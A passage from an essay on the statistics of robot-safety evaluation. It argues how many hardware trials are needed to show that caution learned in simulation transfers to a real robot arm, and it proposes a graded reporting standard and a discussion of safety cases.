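Violation rates per exposure are also needed, because a policy can lower its rate per trial by failing before it reaches the hazard. Suppose that on hardware the baseline policy carries the bowl past the box in every trial and hits the box in 30% of them. The safety-trained policy drops the bowl early in half of its trials and hits the box in 30% of the others. Its violation rate per trial is 15%, so the retained share appears to be 60%. But per exposure, meaning each time the arm passes the box, both policies have a violation rate of 30%, so dropping the bowl accounts for the whole reduction.

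A trial also has to be defined the same way in simulation and on hardware. The Toyota Research Institute team found that its policies were better at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a time limit, but a human operator decided when to end each real run. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real runs, their success rate fell to a similarly low level. Longer trials give an arm more time to hit something, so a mismatch like this could distort the retained share.

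### A perfect match from twenty trials

Suppose the lab now runs each policy 20 times on the robot. The baseline policy hits the box in 6 trials and the safety-trained policy in 1. These rates, 30% and 5%, match the simulated ones, so the estimated retained share is 100%.

The evidence is much weaker than the match suggests. The Newcombe–Wilson 95% interval for the hardware reduction runs from about 1 to 47 percentage points. Dividing by the simulated 25 points gives a retained share of anywhere from 3% to 189%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09, so by that test the lab has not even shown that the safety-trained policy is safer than the baseline. (The interval just excludes zero while the test just misses significance, because Fisher's test is more conservative with small counts.)

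With 20 trials per policy, one extra violation changes that policy's violation rate by 5 percentage points and the retained share by 20. If the safety-trained policy had touched the box one more time and the baseline one fewer, the retained share would have been 60%.

Repeating the experiment at the same size would not help the lab much. Even if all the caution transferred, so that the true hardware rates are 30% and 5%, Fisher's test on 20 trials per policy would give a significant result only about 45% of the time.

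A Bayesian analysis of the same counts, with a uniform prior on each rate, is more encouraging. It gives about a 2% probability that the safety-trained policy is the more dangerous of the two, and roughly an 80% probability that the robot retained at least half of the reduction. Those are reasonable grounds for running more trials, but they still leave about a 20% chance that most of the caution was lost.

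The lab might instead test whether the hardware reduction differs from the simulated one. The two estimates are identical, so the test would find no difference, but with so few trials it would also fail to detect a large loss of caution.

### How many trials the retained share needs

The number of trials needed depends on how precisely the lab wants to estimate the share. The table gives the number of hardware trials needed per policy for each of three goals, assuming that the true hardware rates equal the simulated ones.

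| Baseline and safety-trained rates | Show some reduction | Show that the robot retained at least half | Estimate the share to within 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 2% | 17 | 45 | 111 |
| 30% and 5% | 36 | 102 | 254 |
| 10% and 1% | 100 | 305 | 759 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | about 7,300 | about 18,100 |

The numbers for showing some reduction come from the usual formula for comparing two rates, with 80% power. To show that the robot retained at least half, the lab has to rule out a hardware reduction of less than half the simulated one. At a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power, this takes approximately

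n = 6.18 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (D/2)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hardware rates and D is the simulated reduction. For rates of 30% and 5%, that is 6.18 × 0.2575 / 0.125², or 102 trials per policy. These are approximations, and they are roughest where the expected number of violations is small.

The test needs many more trials if the robot loses some caution. If the robot actually retained three quarters of the 25-point reduction, showing that it retained at least half would take about 490 trials per policy, because the true value would be much closer to the threshold.

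All these figures are calculated as if the simulated rates were exact. With 1,000 simulated runs per policy, the 95% margin of error on the 25-point reduction is about 3 points either way, and with 10,000 it is about 1. Simulations on this scale are usually easy to run, and the uncertainty in the retained share then comes almost entirely from the hardware trials.

### Protocols that labs could borrow

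Roboticists have already published much of the procedure for such an experiment, though they designed it to measure task success.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues focus on keeping the comparison fair. They ask for criteria written beforehand, an independent scorer, and blind, interleaved trials. In these trials, an operator who doesn't know which policy is running tests them all in one session, switching between them and matching the starting scenes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues would also keep the people who recorded the demonstrations out of the testing, because they know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well.

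The shirt-folding results show why the starting scenes matter. Two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs from the same five layouts. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from another. If the lab had tested one policy mainly on the easy layouts and the other mainly on the hard ones, it could have found a large difference caused only by the layouts. A comparison of collision rates would have the same problem if the box stood closer to the arm's path for one policy than for the other.

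They also ask for a description of each kind of failure. In their energy-bar test, two policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too soon, while the second always picked it up but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. Two policies with equal collision counts could differ just as much, for example if one brushes the box with its elbow and the other drives the bowl into it.

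The recommendations don't set a minimum number of trials. The Toyota Research Institute team chose to run 50 hardware trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. It grouped the hardware trials into bundles that each used one starting scene, which the operator restored before every run. Within each bundle, the policies ran in random order, and the operator didn't know which was which. The team made the tasks difficult, aiming for a success rate of around 50%, which makes differences between policies easier to see, as hazardous scenes do in a safety test.

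Fifty trials per policy would be enough to detect a reduction from 30% to 5%, but the estimate of the retained share would still have a margin of error of about 56 percentage points either way. Even for task success, the team could measure many of its effects only with larger samples than usual, and it warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

The team also acknowledges that its intervals apply to particular trained policies and don't account for randomness in training. After the hardware tests, it found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the tests would have cost too much, so the team measured the error's effect in simulation and reported it. A lab in the same position would have a valid hardware result for the policy it tested but none for the corrected policy.

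The October 2026 survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* derives its trial counts from statistical formulas. Besides about 100 trials for a single rate, it proposes 57 matched pairs, in which both policies start from the same scene, to detect a 20-point difference between them. The formula is

pairs = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

where δ is the difference between the two rates and d is the share of scenes in which the policies have different outcomes. The count of 57 assumes that they disagree in 30% of scenes. If they disagreed in half of them, the lab would need 96 pairs, and pairing would have saved nothing.

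For violation rates of 30% and 5%, the same formula gives 29 to 38 pairs. The lower figure applies if the safety-trained policy hits the box only in scenes where the baseline does too, and the higher one if the two policies' violations are unrelated. Matching the scenes saves at most about a fifth of the trials in this example, but it also prevents one policy from getting easier scenes than the other.

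For transfer, the survey proposes measuring the correlation between real and simulated results from matching scenes. With 100 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.79. Telling apart two correlations that differ by 0.1 takes about 457 pairs, which the survey describes as more suitable for a shared benchmark than a single paper. The correlation measures how well the simulator predicts which scenes will go wrong. It can't replace the retained share, because a simulator might rank scenes correctly for each policy and still overstate how much the training helped.

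According to the survey, nobody has yet run its protocol, and its trial counts assume success rates near 50% and a rate of disagreement that the literature doesn't report.

### A graded standard

According to Gao and colleagues, a score supports a claim only together with its criterion, the test setting, the assessment method, and the comparison. The same 20 trials can therefore provide ample evidence for one claim and almost none for another. The standard below combines the three protocols with the sample-size calculations. No lab or standards body has adopted it, and its thresholds are debatable.

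| Claim | Minimum hardware trials | Exposures | Controls | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It behaved safely in these runs | One, if the paper reports every run | State how many trials had one | Rule written beforehand; independent scorer | All attempts, stops and exclusions; contacts in failed trials |
| It is safer than the baseline | Enough for 80% power: 36 per policy for 30% against 5%, 100 for 10% against 1% | Give rates per exposure for both policies | As above, plus the same policy without safety training, matched scenes, random order, a blind operator and identical safeguards | Both counts, the test chosen beforehand, and an interval for the difference |
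| Its violation rate is below p | About 3/p without a violation: 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% | The same number, if p is a rate per exposure | Rule written beforehand; independent scorer; unchanged policy; a new scene for each trial, drawn at random from a stated range | The range of scenes, the count and the upper bound |
| Its caution transferred | Enough to show that the robot retained at least half: 102 per policy for 30% against 5% | Give rates per exposure in simulation and on hardware | All controls for the baseline comparison, plus the same scenes, rule and time limit in simulation, and at least 1,000 simulated runs per policy | All four rates and an interval for the retained share |

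Every claim needs the complete log and the prewritten rule. Requiring the robot to keep at least half of the benefit seen in simulation is a judgement, based on the view that "transferred" would be misleading if most of that benefit were missing on hardware. A lab could set a higher threshold before the trials, but it would then need to run more of them.

In the example with 6 and 1 violations in 20 trials each, the lab could report those counts and a 95% upper bound of 22% on the safety-trained policy's violation rate. It could call the comparison promising, but it couldn't claim that the policy is safer than the baseline, let alone that the caution transferred. None of the five safety papers compared earlier gives all four violation rates, so none meets the standard for transfer.

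The minimums assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial robot tasks, recommends that tests without resets between jobs use the whole run as the unit of analysis or account for dependence between jobs within it. A lab that performed 100 carries in five continuous sessions might have to treat them as little more than five observations.

A claim about a training method needs evidence from several trained policies. A claim about a robot model needs evidence from more than one robot, since two robots of the same model can differ in hardware and calibration. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each policy on two robots for this reason.

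### Is this too expensive?

Showing that the robot retained at least half of a reduction from 30% to 5% takes 204 hardware trials, fewer than the 350 that the *SafeDojo* team ran. At Sandhu and colleagues' manual pace, the 204 trials would take about 14 hours, or two working days.

Some teams run far more trials. The main comparison in *Learning from Fleet Experience* covers five learned methods and five tasks, including folding clothes and assembling a stool. Each method attempted each task 120 times, for a total of 3,000 trials. Human operators performed another 600 by remote control as a reference.

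*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that the survey's protocol would require 942 trials for two policies and three tasks. These would take about 16 hours at a minute per trial, not counting repairs or scoring, but about 64 hours at Sandhu and colleagues' pace. The paper presents incentives as a greater concern. Reviewers would have to prefer 57 matched trials on one task to 20 unmatched trials on each of five, and the survey found no sign that they do.

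Sequential tests, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success*, and the paired simulation of Badithela and colleagues can reduce the number of hardware trials needed, but neither helps much when violations are rare.

Besides taking time, testing the baseline policy risks damage, because it would hit the box about 30 times in 102 trials. The lab can reduce that risk by using a plastic bowl and a foam box with a contact sensor, and by limiting the arm's speed equally for both policies. The slower speed then becomes a condition of the claim. If the hazard is a person's hand, the lab has to use a padded dummy instead, and the result applies to the dummy.

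The objection is correct for small differences. Showing that a reduction from 2% to 1% mostly survived would take about 14,600 trials, or nearly 1,000 hours, which few labs could justify for one paper. But the difficulty of running that many trials doesn't make 20 trials more informative. The lab can still publish its four rates and say that the hardware result is inconclusive.

### Does it punish early research?

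A student testing a new training method on one borrowed robot, with three weeks until a deadline, may not manage 204 trials. If journals required that many for every paper, some good ideas would be published late or not at all, and well-funded labs would gain a further advantage.

The standard limits what a paper may claim, so a paper on a small experiment can meet it by making a modest claim. For example, a paper could report that "the arm touched the box in 1 of 20 trials with safety training and 6 of 20 without, a difference that could be due to chance." Similarly, one success was enough to support Miller and colleagues' claim about lifting a mannequin.

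Small experiments can also be pooled. If five labs each ran 20 trials per policy with the same rule and similar scenes, together they would have 100 per policy, close to the number needed for the transfer claim. An analyst would have to allow for differences between the labs, and all five would have to publish their results regardless of outcome. The pooled trials would cover more varied conditions than 100 trials in one room.

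I think the objection succeeds against a fixed minimum number of trials per task. Early on, a lab often learns more from 20 trials on each of five tasks than from 100 on one, because variety exposes more kinds of failure. Such a lab should spread its trials across tasks. It can then describe the failures it found and leave precise rates for a later experiment.

### Safeguards and safety cases

Engineers normally need more than trial counts to decide whether a dangerous machine is safe. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a robot arm, the argument might rest mainly on a fence, a speed limit and an emergency stop, with the learned policy's behaviour playing a minor part. It would then make little difference to the safety case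 whether 20 or 200 trials supported the claim that caution transferred.

Safeguards can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a lab wants to show with 95% confidence that harmful contact happens in fewer than 1 in 2,000 trials. Testing the whole system directly would take 5,990 trials without a harmful contact. But harmful contact happens only if the policy heads for the obstacle and the automatic stop then fails. If the first happens in under 5% of trials and the stop then fails in under 1% of cases, the combined rate is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. To show both limits together with 95% confidence, the lab needs 72 trials in which the policy never heads for the obstacle and 368 tests in which the stop always works, for a total of 440. The stop tests are also quick, because an operator can trigger the stop on purpose.

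The calculation holds only if the 368 stop tests resemble the emergencies that the policy causes. A stop that works whenever an operator waves a hand in front of the camera may fail when glare hides the box. If the policy uses the same camera, the glare may also have sent the arm towards the box. The stop would then fail most often in the trials where it is needed.

Learned or vision-based safeguards need testing for the same reason. *SafeDojo* tested its version of the AEGIS safety filter in simulation on 16 tasks, with the obstacle near the target. The robot avoided collisions in every episode on two tasks, one of which the filtered policy never completed. On another task, putting orange juice in a basket, it avoided collisions in only 40% of episodes. The paper recommends combining its safety training with runtime monitoring and human oversight, and warns that relying on learned safety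 signals alone could create false confidence.

Even with a safety case, engineers need to know whether caution transferred. If a stop fails 1% of the time and the policy heads for the obstacle in 5% of trials, harmful contact occurs in 0.05% of trials. If the policy loses its caution on hardware and heads for the obstacle in 30% of trials, the rate rises to 0.3%. An engineer who used the 5% figure from simulation would underestimate the risk sixfold, even if they had measured the stop's failure rate correctly.

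A lab can avoid depending on transfer by assuming that the policy sends the arm toward the obstacle in every trial. A stop with a failure rate below 0.05% would still meet the target, and 5,990 successful stop tests would be enough to show that. The lab could then call the robot safe under the tested conditions without claiming anything about what the policy learned in simulation.
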